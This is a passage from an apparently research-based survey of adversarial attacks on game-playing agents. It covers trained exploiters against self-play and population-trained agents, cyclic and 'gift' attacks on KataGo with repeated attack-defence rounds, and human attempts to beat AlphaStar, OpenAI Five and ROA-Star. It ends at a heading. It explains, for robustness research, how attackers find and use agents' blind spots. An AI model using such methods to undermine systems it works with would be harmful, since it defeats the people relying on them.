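| Attacks on self-play agents | The average attacker was ahead after fewer than 15 million steps | Attackers scored almost twice as much as the normal opponent |
| Attacks on population-trained agents | With 80 opponents, attackers needed almost twice as many steps | Attackers needed at least as many steps as the victim's own training to do better than its training opponents |
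| Effect of adding opponents | More protection, but with diminishing returns | No clear benefit beyond two |

The population therefore delayed attackers but did not stop them. Attackers trained twice as much as the main agent got ahead in both games, though only slightly in Simple Push.

Protection in Laser Tag also took a lot of training. The main agent and each of its $n$ opponents trained for 25 million steps, for a total of $25(n+1)$ million. With 80 opponents, that is about 2 billion steps, 81 times as many as for self-play, while the number of steps an attacker needed did not quite double. An attacker still needed fewer than 30 million steps, about 1.5 per cent of the defender's total.

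Czempin and Gleave think this is often acceptable. A developer may be able to limit how many games an outsider can play against the agent, and usually has more computing power than a casual attacker. Extra self-play tends to be useless once an agent has stopped improving, but the developer can still use additional computing power to train a larger population. They do not expect a larger population to stop an opponent with the resources of a government.

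The factor of $n+1$ arises because every opponent keeps learning. Frozen opponents need much less compute. The racing agent in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* saved a copy of itself every 100 rounds of training. By the end it had about 55 past versions to race against, in addition to its 20 fixed opponents, and training took around 27 hours on one graphics card. But frozen opponents cannot adapt to find new weaknesses as the main agent changes, which is the main reason to use opponents that learn.

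### When self-play held out better

In one Laser Tag result, self-play agents looked more robust on average than population-trained agents by the end of a long attack. Czempin and Gleave trained the attackers for 50 million steps, twice as many as the victims. Attackers of population-trained agents kept improving and on average ended up ahead. Against self-play agents, the average attacker got worse after about 20 million steps.

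This doesn't necessarily mean they were safer. If an attacker was winning after 20 million steps and further training made it worse, whoever trained it could still use the earlier copy. Czempin and Gleave suggest that training an attacker against a self-play agent may be less stable. The best copy's score from each attack would measure exploitability better than the average score at the end.

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* compares five agents under 432 versions of one attack on their observations, and warns that an agent with a good average may still fail catastrophically against a few of them. It recommends looking at the worst results instead. An evaluation with fifteen attackers per condition could easily miss such cases.

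However, part of the difference does seem to be real. Some of the self-play agents in Laser Tag were hard to attack and others were not, whereas attacks on population-trained agents gave more consistent results. A developer with enough computing power for 81 training runs might do better to train 81 self-play agents, attack each one and keep the toughest. Czempin and Gleave did not make this comparison, so their experiment shows that a population can help but not that it is the best use of the same computing power.

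An agent's exploitability can also depend on when training stops. In *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022), the exploitability of ordinary PSRO with learned best responses fluctuated during training on Leduc poker, while that of a modified version fell much more smoothly. An attack on one frozen copy therefore measures exploitability at only one point in training, and it may be higher or lower at other points.

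### How many opponents are enough

If the required population grows with the number of possible states, this defence is unlikely to be practical in large games, because the agent would need more opponents and each would take longer to train. Czempin and Gleave think the number of high-level strategies matters more. Some tiny games defined by a payoff table have many strategies that counter one another, while some video games with complex graphics have only a few sensible ways to play.

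The theory of layered games supports them, because in such games the sufficient population size depends on the width of the widest layer, not the size of the game.

Their own experiments are consistent with this but don't settle it. Simple Push offers only a few broad plans, and two opponents were enough. Laser Tag allows more variation, and attackers took longer to succeed as the population grew to 80. But agents also see more in Laser Tag, where they observe a window of 20 by 21 cells, than in Simple Push, where they receive a few positions and a token. The weakness in Simple Push also came largely from the artificial token channel, and agents may need very little variety in their opponents to learn to ignore meaningless messages. Separating the effect of the number of workable strategies from the effect of the inputs would require games that differ only in the first.

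Other work has found that adding opponents soon helps less. In 2020, Vinitsky and colleagues trained single agents against populations of adversaries that disturbed the physics of a simulation, and saw diminishing returns at fairly small population sizes. Czempin and Gleave suggest this may be because such disturbances allow less variety than a real opponent does, and because the adversaries had to share a fixed training budget. *DiffFP* (2025), which proposes a form of fictitious play for continuous movement, describes a similar problem with populations in general, where a limited budget forces each best response to stop training early and the population fills up with poorly trained opponents.

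The kind of training opponent matters as well as the number. Czempin and Gleave expected training against a population to help because a new attacker, which learns in much the same way as the training opponents did, will probably resemble one of them. *PoolFlip* (2025) illustrates this with a cyber-defence game in which players pay to take control of a resource. The PSRO-trained agent did best against unseen opponents whose timing was a multiple of the interval it had trained on. When the researchers added past versions of the agent to its training pool, it did worse against the simple hand-written opponents already in it.

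Physical contests add a difficulty because most movements a humanoid body can make end in a fall. *RoboStriker* (2026) trains simulated humanoid boxers with neural fictitious self-play, but lets them choose only from a compressed set of movements learned beforehand. According to the paper, this is because fictitious self-play often collapses when agents control every motor directly. The restriction keeps the boxers upright, but it probably also excludes opponents like the one in You Shall Not Pass that won by falling to the ground. An attacker with direct control of the motors could make movements that no training opponent could.

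### Attacks on PSRO and league agents

Neither the robot study nor the Laser Tag study tested attacks on agents trained with PSRO or a full league, so their results do not show how well such agents resist attack. Other researchers have tested this in video games.

Ding, Su and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies*, trained agents with several methods in six two-player games. They then froze the agents and trained a new attacker from scratch against each. For fictitious self-play and PSRO they froze the whole mixture of policies, which is what the theorems are about. The table gives the attacker's best average score against the most robust agent from each method. Anything above zero means that the attacker was winning:

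| Game | Self-play | Fictitious self-play | Neural fictitious self-play | PSRO | Nash DQN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slime Volleyball | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Boxing | 68.9 | 89.3 | 27.6 | 85.2 | −74.6 |
| Double Dunk | 5.8 | 6.0 | 2.6 | 7.0 | −0.3 |
| Pong | 4.8 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 5.0 | −1.7 |
| Tennis | 4.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.5 | −0.4 |
| Surround | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

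PSRO was no harder to exploit than self-play in most of these games, although the results varied so much between runs that the small differences mean little. The last column shows results for Ding and colleagues' own method. It estimates the value of every pair of actions the two players could take at a given moment and solves that small game for an equilibrium, so it needs no population. In a variant, the agent also trained against an exploiter that kept learning alongside it. Attackers scored higher against this variant than against the original in five of the six games.

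The attackers trained on only a fifth as many games as the agents had. Longer attacks on the most robust agents made a clear difference only in Double Dunk. Ding and colleagues also tested their attacker in small games whose equilibrium they could calculate, where it earned almost as much as a perfect attacker would. But this is an easy test because many different replies earn about the same against an equilibrium policy, so it doesn't show that the attacker would find a single well-hidden mistake.

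In Boxing, some self-play agents learned to stay in a corner and avoid all contact. Ding and colleagues note that hiding there works well against opponents that never learned to look for them in the corner. Once an attacker learned to reach the corner, it quickly began to score heavily.

The Street Fighter experiments of Li and colleagues allow a similar comparison that includes league training. "Independent learning" here means that two agents train only against each other's current version. Each cell gives the result for the agent on the left of the screen and then for the one on the right:

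| Training method | Training steps (millions) | Elo | New attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent learning | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

All of these agents started from a network that had learned to beat the game's built-in opponent, and attackers won 99 per cent of games against that network. Attackers won less often after league training or PSRO, but hardly less often than after independent learning. Judging by its rating, the league agent would win about 97 per cent of games against the independent learner on the left side, yet a new attacker beat the two almost equally often. On the right side, the attacker did slightly better against the league agent, which had trained on about 14 times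 as many steps.

The league in this experiment had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each side. In Li and colleagues' results from one stage of training, a main exploiter beat all the earlier versions of the main agent, and the current main agent beat nearly everything in the league. That agent had learned to counter the exploiters it met, but this gave it very little protection against a new one.

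Both projects were small, and win rates near 100 per cent are a coarse measure. Counting how many steps an attacker needs, as Czempin and Gleave did, might reveal differences between the methods that the final win rates don't show.

### Weaknesses that people could use

No human player took part in Gleave and colleagues' experiments or in Czempin and Gleave's, so neither study shows which of these weaknesses a person would find. The attacks suggest that a person would find some but not others. A person could not perform the contortions that make a runner fall, but kneeling in the middle of a sumo ring and lying down in a runner's path are simple ideas. A person could probably try both with a controller that handled balance and basic movements. A human boxer would also find an opponent in a corner much sooner than an attacker that begins with random moves.

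Researchers can also look for weaknesses by searching for difficult situations instead of training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) applies this method to TiZero, a trained agent for simulated football. The search divides the pitch into 160 areas by ball position, repeatedly alters the starting positions, and keeps those from which some other agent would have done much better than TiZero. It found several kinds of mistakes, including some involving the offside rule. Such a search can reveal blunders that an attacker would have to play thousands of games to reach. It doesn't show that an opponent can bring about those situations in a real match, though a human player who knew of them could try.

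Trained attackers can also miss simple strategies that work better than their own. In its shared-resource experiment, *Learning to Contest* measured robustness with an attacker that learned when to claim more than its share and could learn to back down when the group resisted. A selfish member that always claimed the resource gained more than this attacker when conflict carried a heavy penalty, which was also when the league-trained group had appeared most robust. The game is not a duel and the attacker was a program, but anyone could try the same strategy without training.

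## Trained attackers against superhuman Go programs

KataGo's losses to trained attackers can't be explained by weak play, because it plays far better than any professional. The simulated robots played below human standard, so their falls might only show that weak agents make bad mistakes. An opponent can also influence KataGo only by placing a stone or passing, which gives an attacker much less to work with than a robot's many joints.

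In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board, usually of 19 by 19 points. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The Go program KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search that uses the network to explore possible continuations. Visits per move measure the amount of search. Tseng and colleagues estimate that a KataGo network from December 2023 is already superhuman at 64 visits.

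### Planning with the victim's own network

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained their attacker in much the same way as KataGo itself, with a network and a search. The main difference is that the attacker's search uses its own network to choose its own moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. A program that trains by self-play can use its own network for both sides because it plays against itself, but an attacker that did so would plan against the wrong opponent. The attacker can submit any position to KataGo's network but cannot read that network's weights.

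The prediction is approximate because it treats KataGo as playing without search. An exact simulation would multiply the attacker's computation by KataGo's number of visits. Exact simulation helped some attackers a great deal, raising one attacker's win rate from 15 to 88 per cent. The strongest attacker did equally well with the approximate prediction against KataGo with up to 128 visits, although exact simulation may still help against more search.

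An attacker that starts from random play would lose every game against a strong KataGo and might learn nothing, as probably happened to the chess attacker of Timbers and colleagues. Wang and colleagues avoided this by first training their attacker against an early version of KataGo that didn't search. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they moved it to a later version or allowed KataGo more search. KataGo's training method also trains the network to predict details such as who will own each point at the end, so the attacker could learn from games it lost.

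A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker won by inducing KataGo to pass while behind under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. Training the attacker took 20 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), or 0.13 per cent of KataGo's own training. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

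They trained a second attacker against the patched program, for 2,223 GPU-days. That is between a tenth and a seventh of KataGo's training, depending on how one estimates the latter. The new attacker also beat KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The attacker used only 600 visits. Extra search reduces the weakness but is not a practical fix, because ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

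### Groups that form a loop

The second attacker wins by getting KataGo to build a ring-shaped group. The attacker places some stones, lets KataGo surround them, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside it, which an amateur would easily do. Instead it plays elsewhere until the attacker fills the ring's last liberty and captures the whole group, which is usually large enough to decide the game. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, often until one move before the capture.

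KataGo's developer, David Wu, has suggested that the network estimates whether a group is safe by combining local patterns, in a way that fails for large loops. Self-play gives it little chance to correct this error, because trying to capture a loop is a poor plan against an opponent who responds, and two copies of KataGo share the same error, so neither is likely to attack.

Other programs have the same weakness. Without any further training, the attacker won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the attacker was still planning as if KataGo were its opponent, and a player that loses to amateurs should hardly win at all. Tseng and colleagues add that cyclic attacks, as they call this family of strategies, also work against Sai, Golaxy and FineArt. (Some of the evidence for this comes from people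 who copied the strategy.)

### Adding positions by hand

Wu responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. He later added positions that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But Tseng and colleagues report that fine-tuning, which means training an existing network further, brought its win rate against a defended network from zero back up to 92 per cent. Attackers won less often when KataGo searched more:

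| KataGo network | Extra training for the attacker (GPU-days) | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | 1,155 | 47% | not given |
| December 2023 | 1,098 | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 293 | 75% | 56% |

The attackers in the last two rows both started from the one in the first row. The most heavily defended network therefore took the least extra work to beat, although luck may explain part of this. Tseng and colleagues think the December attacker happened to learn a narrow version of the strategy that was hard to improve.

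They also found an attack that involves no loop. In this "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and some of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost survive. KataGo trained under this rule, and its network receives a marker for every move that the rule forbids. The attacker won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply with more search.

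Wu added positions from the gift attack and the newest cyclic attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the gift attacker's win rate had dropped from 91 per cent to zero at 512 visits, and the cyclic attacker's from 65 to 3 per cent at 4,096 visits. Training therefore works well against a known attacker, but the 75 per cent in the last row of the table comes from a new attacker playing the same May network.

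### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-made positions always lag behind the attackers. Tseng and colleagues therefore tested whether automatic, repeated training could use up the supply of attacks. They began with the undefended KataGo and the original cyclic attacker, and went through nine rounds:

1. Freeze the latest attacker and train the defender, which plays 18 per cent of its games against that attacker and 82 per cent against itself.
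2. Stop when the defender's win rate levels off.
3. Freeze the defender and train the attacker further, first against a defender with little search and then against one with more.
4. Stop when the attacker wins most of its games at the target level of search or has used up its computing budget.

The defender learned only from its own moves, so a game against the attacker provided half as much data as a self-play game. The 18 per cent of games played against the attacker therefore supplied about a tenth of the data. In preliminary tests, a share of at least 20 per cent often damaged the defender's ordinary play, while a share of 5 per cent or less made it slower to learn a defence.

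| Round | Training the defender (GPU-days) | Training the attacker (GPU-days) | Most search the attacker trained against (visits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

Training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. To save time, Tseng and colleagues stopped training several of the middle attackers while they were still facing defenders that used very little search, so the next defender may have learned less from those rounds.

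Each defender quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of its games against the previous attacker at 256 visits, but rarely all of them, even though the attackers played badly by ordinary standards. The final defender also beat all the earlier attackers, losing only a few per cent of games. It played slightly worse than the original KataGo in ordinary games, losing 66 per cent of them to it when both used 4,096 visits, but it remained far stronger than any human.

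Tseng and colleagues then tested the final defender against three attackers it had never met:

| Attacker | Starting point | Training as a share of the defender's | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ninth attacker | The eighth attacker | 26% | not given | 59% | 42% |
| "Atari" attacker | An early version of the original attacker, from before it used loops | 5% | 81% | 4% | not given |
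| "Stalling" attacker | The finished original attacker | 9% | 91% | 5% | not given |

The 26 per cent counts every attacker in the line, back to random play. Someone who already had the eighth attacker would have needed only the 1,005 GPU-days of the last round, which is less than 4 per cent of the defender's total. (The defender's total in turn includes the cost of all the attackers it trained against.)

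The atari attacker never played the eight earlier defenders, so it is the closest to an outsider. ("Atari" is the Go term for a group with one liberty left.) It gets the defender to build a ring held together by bamboo joints, which are links with two possible connecting points. This shape is normally strong because if an opponent plays on one point, the defender can connect at the other. The attacker then threatens to cut one of the joints. The defender completes the link, but the connecting stone fills the ring's last liberty, and the attacker captures the whole ring.

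With little search, the defender was no harder to attack than the original KataGo. The atari attacker won more than 60 per cent of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days of training, sooner than the first cyclic attacker did against an undefended program. At 4,096 visits, however, the atari and stalling attackers almost always lost. The repeated training therefore protected the defender when it used a lot of search, at least against new attackers trained with modest compute.

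It is unclear how much more training would have been needed to break that protection. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against a searching KataGo. The atari attacker had levelled off when Tseng and colleagues stopped training it, and it may have reached its limit or a similar pause. The ninth attacker had trained only against 512 visits or fewer but won 42 per cent of its games at 65,536 visits, so winning strategies do exist at that level of search.

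### Why nine attackers were not enough

The run looks more like the bigger-number game than rock-paper-scissors. In the bigger-number game, every new policy beats all its predecessors and the latest one is still easy to beat. Forgetting, which makes self-play fail in rock-paper-scissors, does not explain this failure, because the defender's training data kept the games from all earlier rounds and each defender could still beat the old attackers. Each successful attacker could also beat all the earlier defenders.

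All nine attackers used loops, but in different ways. The second put a very large group inside the loop, while the ninth used a tiny one. The fourth, fifth and sixth let the defender invade their territory and cut off the inner group. The seventh and eighth used ko fights, in which the players repeatedly recapture a single stone.

A person would see all of these as the same attack, which can be answered by capturing the inner stones in time. The defender learned to answer each version without learning this general rule. If an agent trained against a population of opponents learns a separate response to each one, the number of opponents it needs depends on how many versions of a strategy exist, not on how many ideas a person would consider distinct.

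The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did poorly because of their training, since the ninth attacker beat the same defenders. Without that result, their failures could have looked like a sign that the defence was nearly complete, much like the main exploiters' declining success in AlphaStar's league.

### A different type of network

KataGo and the other programs with this weakness probably all use convolutional networks, which build up a view of the board from small neighbourhoods and so might have particular trouble recognising a large loop. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. The program played at about the level of top professionals with 32,768 visits.

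The original attacker won 2.5 per cent of games against the transformer at 512 visits, and a fine-tuned version won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. As the transformer's ordinary play improved, it became more vulnerable to the original attacker. In one position on an 11-by-11 board, the program gave White an 80 per cent chance of winning although Black was winning. Changing a single stone to break the loop lowered its estimate of White's chances to 2 per cent, which was correct.

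This makes self-play, or deep learning more generally, a more likely cause than convolution. The type of network may still matter. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues built a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games from Wang and colleagues' attacker, this mixed network reduced what they call the attack probability from 70 to 24 per cent. But those games came from a fixed attacker that had trained against another program. Training KataGo on hand-made positions protected it even better against a fixed attacker, yet it still lost once the attacker was fine-tuned. Nobody has published the result of training a new attacker against the mixed network.

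### How the loop differs from a league

The nine rounds resemble league training in that a defender repeatedly meets agents trained to beat it. Most of the other parts differ:

| | AlphaStar's league | Nine-round loop in Go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who learns at the same time | 12 agents | One agent, as attacker and defender take turns |
| Attackers aimed at the defender | Three main exploiters that repeatedly start afresh | One line, with each attacker fine-tuned from the last |
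| Attackers aimed at the whole population | Six league exploiters | None |
| The defender's opponents | Itself, past agents of all types and current main agents | Itself and the latest attacker |
| How it remembers old opponents | It plays them again | Their games stay in its training data |
| Where attackers get their first ideas | Human games | The original attacker, which began with random play |
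| Computing for attackers compared with defenders | About 3 to 1 | 18 to 1 |

The loop's results therefore do not show that a league would fail in Go. The loop's most obvious weakness is its single line of attackers. Training puts little pressure on an attacker that starts with a working cyclic strategy to find a different one, so the defender faced nine variations of the same strategy.

Attackers trained from a different starting point were more varied. The atari attacker and the gift attacker started from the early version that did not yet use cyclic attacks. The atari attacker found an unusual cyclic attack and the gift attacker found a completely different weakness, though against different victims. A league that reset its exploiters to such a starting point would probably have found more kinds of attack than the training loop did.

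League exploiters would probably have added less, since each successful attacker already beat all the defenders so far. The training process lacked attackers that won in different ways, and an exploiter that beats every defender with another cyclic attack does not add that variety.

Compute is the main obstacle to a larger league. The atari attacker needed about 1,240 GPU-days of training beyond its starting point. A hundred such attackers would need about 124,000 GPU-days, more than four times the compute used to train the final defender, including KataGo's original training. A Go league as large as AlphaStar's would have to give each exploiter far less training. With a few hundred GPU-days, the original attacker would have stopped before its breakthrough.

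### Whether PSRO would find these attacks

Wang and colleagues suggest that PSRO, leagues or population-based training might produce more robust Go programs, but would require more computation. Tseng and colleagues similarly suggest that PSRO, or the R-NaD method used to train the Stratego program DeepNash, may automatically discover strategies like the cyclic attack and train them away. Neither group tested these suggestions.

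Mixing opponents as PSRO does would probably have changed little in the nine-round loop. Each successful attacker beat all the earlier defenders, and each defender beat the earlier attackers, so an equilibrium of the payoff table would put most of its weight on the newest attackers and defenders, which the loop already trained against.

Discovering the attack is the harder part. Tseng and colleagues started an attacker from KataGo's own network, and its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point other attackers had clearly improved. They cannot rule out that it would have improved later. In Go, training each new PSRO policy from an earlier one, as Song and colleagues did in football, may therefore make the weakness harder to find, because a strong player has already learned to avoid the odd-looking moves that a cyclic attack requires.

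Starting each policy from random play avoids this problem but takes a lot of compute. If every best response took as much compute as the original cyclic attacker, 50 rounds would require about 111,000 GPU-days, roughly five times the compute used to train the KataGo network that the attacker beat. PSRO would also need a learner as effective as the one Wang and colleagues built, which trained against gradually harder opponents and had access to the victim's network. With such a learner, PSRO could well find the cyclic attack, but mostly because of the learner.

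Regularisation keeps DeepNash's play varied, but varied play alone is unlikely to produce a plan as long as a cyclic attack requires.

The weakness largely disappears on smaller boards, where testing these ideas would take less compute. The attackers' characteristic strategies won only on boards of at least 11 by 11, and some needed 15 by 15. The attackers won some games on 7-by-7 and 8-by-8 boards, but by playing ordinary Go. Tseng and colleagues recommend boards of at least 13 by 13 for further work. Exact measurements in small games may therefore miss weaknesses that a training method leaves in larger games.

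Tseng and colleagues also propose making the existing loop more efficient. Defending against a known attack takes few resources, so a faster way of producing varied attackers would let a defender train against many more of them. A defender that learned the general rule from a few examples would need fewer attackers. A third possibility is to keep updating the defender while it is under attack. This would remove the fixed target that all these attacks depend on, but it would not help people who download a finished network.

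### KataGo's defences in 2025 and 2026

According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, which lists specially trained versions, one network released in April 2025 may lack some fixes for blind spots because training to fix them was continuing through 2025. So the main networks still get corrections as people find new problems. Tseng and colleagues defeated this approach in 2023 and 2024.

The networks have also become stronger. KataGo's training site added a larger type of network in May 2024 and two very strong ones in March and April 2026. The site's ratings come from about two million games between KataGo networks, which may inflate them slightly, according to the site. Relying on these games is a more serious problem for measuring coverage, because networks that share a blind spot are unlikely to expose it by playing each other.

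The KataGo project has since released a transformer network too. AI Sensei, a service that analyses players' games, found that the new network misreads complicated fights less often. This is only limited evidence that it resists cyclic attacks, because Tseng and colleagues' transformer was also strong in ordinary games and still lost to them.

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. They did not test the larger type released that month because their software would have needed extra work to run it. The current networks may be considerably safer, but higher ratings and two more years of corrections don't establish that. Testing it would require training a new attacker against one of them for at least several hundred GPU-days, and even if that attacker failed, the network might still be vulnerable.

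## Human players against population-trained agents

Games against people reveal different things about an agent depending on what the player knows and how often they can try again. Someone who plays the agent once without knowing it is a program will use their normal strategies. Someone who can play it for hours and watch the recordings can look for weaknesses, and someone who has seen a weakness exploited only has to copy the method.

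| Agent and game | What opponents knew | Chances to try again | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaStar, StarCraft II | Not which games were against a program | Very few | Rating above 99.8% of ranked players |
| OpenAI Five, Dota 2 | That they were playing a program | Four days of open play | People won 0.6% of games |
| DeepMind's agents, Capture the Flag | The same | Twelve hours of practice | People won 25% |
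| ROA-Star, StarCraft II | The same, and they could watch replays | 20 games each | Professionals won 40 to 50% |
| KataGo, Go | A specific weakness | Repeated games | An expert won 14 of 15 |

People did better when they knew more and could practise for longer. But the games, the agents and the skill of the players also differ, and KataGo learned by self-play alone, so the table doesn't rank the training methods.

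### AlphaStar's anonymous games

Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar on StarCraft II's official matchmaking service at three stages of training. After learning to imitate human games, it played 30 games with each race and was rated above 84 per cent of ranked players. After 27 days of league training, it played up to 60 games with each race and reached the top 0.5 per cent. The final agent, after 44 days of league training, played 30 more games with each race.

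AlphaStar played on anonymous accounts against people who had agreed that they might face it. Vinyals and colleagues stopped the second test while AlphaStar's rating was still rising, because its identity had leaked after 50 games. For the final test, they spread the games over several accounts.

The final rating calculation assumes that opponents do not learn from earlier games. A rare strategy can also easily go unseen in thirty games. If one opponent in fifty used a plan that always beat AlphaStar, the plan would have a 55 per cent chance of never coming up. If it did come up, one extra loss would hardly change the rating, because matchmaking pairs players of similar strength, so even very good players lose often.

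Even so, these games revealed AlphaStar's best-known weakness. In replays from this test, players from Grandmaster, the top league, easily beat it with a cannon rush. Huang and colleagues observe that AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively, so it did not know what its opponents were preparing.

Those opponents did not need to study AlphaStar, because the cannon rush was already part of human play. The replays show that the weakness existed, but they do not show how often a player who knew about it could have won.

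The exploiters did prepare AlphaStar for some things people try. Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI* describes a match in which AlphaStar used a single unit to close a gap in its defensive wall of buildings. Oriol Vinyals, one of AlphaStar's developers, attributed this to reinforcement learning and "especially" to the exploiters, which would probably have slipped through an imperfect wall.

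### Exhibition matches

Players who know they are facing a program can try something unusual, but a short match gives them little time to find out what works. In December 2018, an early version of AlphaStar won all five games against each of two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. This version did not have to move a camera around the map as people do, and it could act more often than the later version. Wünsch was also playing a race he does not play professionally.

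A prototype that did have to use a camera then lost a game to Komincz. The prototype may have been weaker, or Komincz may have learned something from the earlier five games, but a single game is not enough to tell.

Wünsch, who also worked on the project, told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar's style before the tighter limits was "a little bit degenerate". It often favoured one type of unit and won with one perfectly executed attack. Such an agent can have large gaps in its strategy that never show, because its opponents lose before they can exploit them.

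### Thousands of teams against OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program that played 80 per cent of its training games against its current version and 20 per cent against past versions. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, Team OG, two games to none.

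Berner and colleagues recognised that one match against champions tested few of the challenges that people could present. A few days after the match, they opened the program to the public for four days to see whether creative or unusual play could exploit it consistently. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4 per cent of them. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games in total.

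The 99.4 per cent includes 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, sometimes before play began. Without those games, people won 42 out of 4,117, or about 1 per cent. That figure probably slightly overstates how well the human teams did, since people often quit because they were losing.

Teams played only 2.3 games on average, so most had little chance to learn from their losses. If all the teams had been equally good and had played equally often, the expected number of wins by teams that had already won would be less than one, but there were 13. The winning teams must have been stronger, played more often, or found something that worked. The totals aren't enough to distinguish these three explanations, and only the last would be evidence of a gap in coverage.

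The event also excluded some strategies from the full game, because players could choose from only 17 of the 117 heroes and could not use items that let them control several units at once. The result is therefore good evidence that strangers rarely beat OpenAI Five at this restricted game, but weaker evidence about what a dedicated team could have done with several weeks of practice.

### Twelve hours of Capture the Flag

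In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) used population-based training, without dedicated exploiters, on 30 agents. The agents learned to capture the other team's flag and usually played with and against agents of similar skill. The researchers then gave two people much more practice.

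In a tournament on maps that were new to both sides, teams of two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than teams of two people. The only people who won a game against two agents had an agent as their teammate.

In a separate test of exploitability, two professional games testers who could talk to each other freely played repeatedly against one fixed pair of agents. After twelve hours of practice, they won only 25 per cent of games and drew 6.3 per cent. A game lasts five minutes, so they could have played at most 144 in that time.

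Two people failed to find a winning strategy in twelve hours. Weaknesses were easier to find because the opponents never changed and the testers had time to try an idea, discuss it and try again, so the result is better evidence of coverage than a similar win rate against strangers would be. It does not prove that no winning strategy exists.

Faster reactions and better aim explain part of the agents' success. By one measure, they responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people. They hit with 80 per cent of their shots, compared with 48 per cent for people. When Jaderberg and colleagues lowered the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents won less often but still did better than people.

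People had the advantage at long range. They made 17 per cent of their hits from more than five map units away, compared with 0.5 per cent for the agents. A human team could try to keep its distance, but it would still have to enter the agents' base to take the flag.

### Professionals looking for weaknesses in ROA-Star

Huang and colleagues tested ROA-Star, their improved version of AlphaStar's league, through repeated play because people learn an opponent's weaknesses over time. Three professionals played 20 games each, ten in one session and ten a week later, and could watch replays during the breaks. The researchers encouraged them to try different ways of finding weaknesses, and two of the three chose to be paid three times as much for a win as for a loss.

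A fourth professional, herO, played two best-of-three matches, winning the second after losing the first.

| Player | World ranking among Protoss players | ROA-Star's wins | Player's wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jieshi | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| Cyan | 25 | 12 | 8 |
| MacSed | 39 | 10 | 10 |
| herO | 2 | 3 | 2 |

ROA-Star led early on against all three players who faced it for 20 games, but its win rate fell as they learned more about it. Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that beat it continually, since its overall win rate against each player was at least 50 per cent.

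However, an overall win rate doesn't show how much the players improved. ROA-Star was ahead of each player in a best-of-five match, so it must have won at least three of the first five games. Jieshi and MacSed therefore each won at least 8 of their last 15. Fifteen games are too few to show they had become the stronger side, but they had clearly caught up, and they might have improved further. Each played twenty games of about ten minutes, or little more than three hours, which is much less than the Capture the Flag testers played.

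One of the professionals also tried a cannon rush. ROA-Star scouted, anticipated it and defended successfully, so it had covered at least one form of the strategy that beat AlphaStar. All the games were Protoss against Protoss on one map, which left out many of the strategies people use in StarCraft.

### Copying the Go attacks by hand

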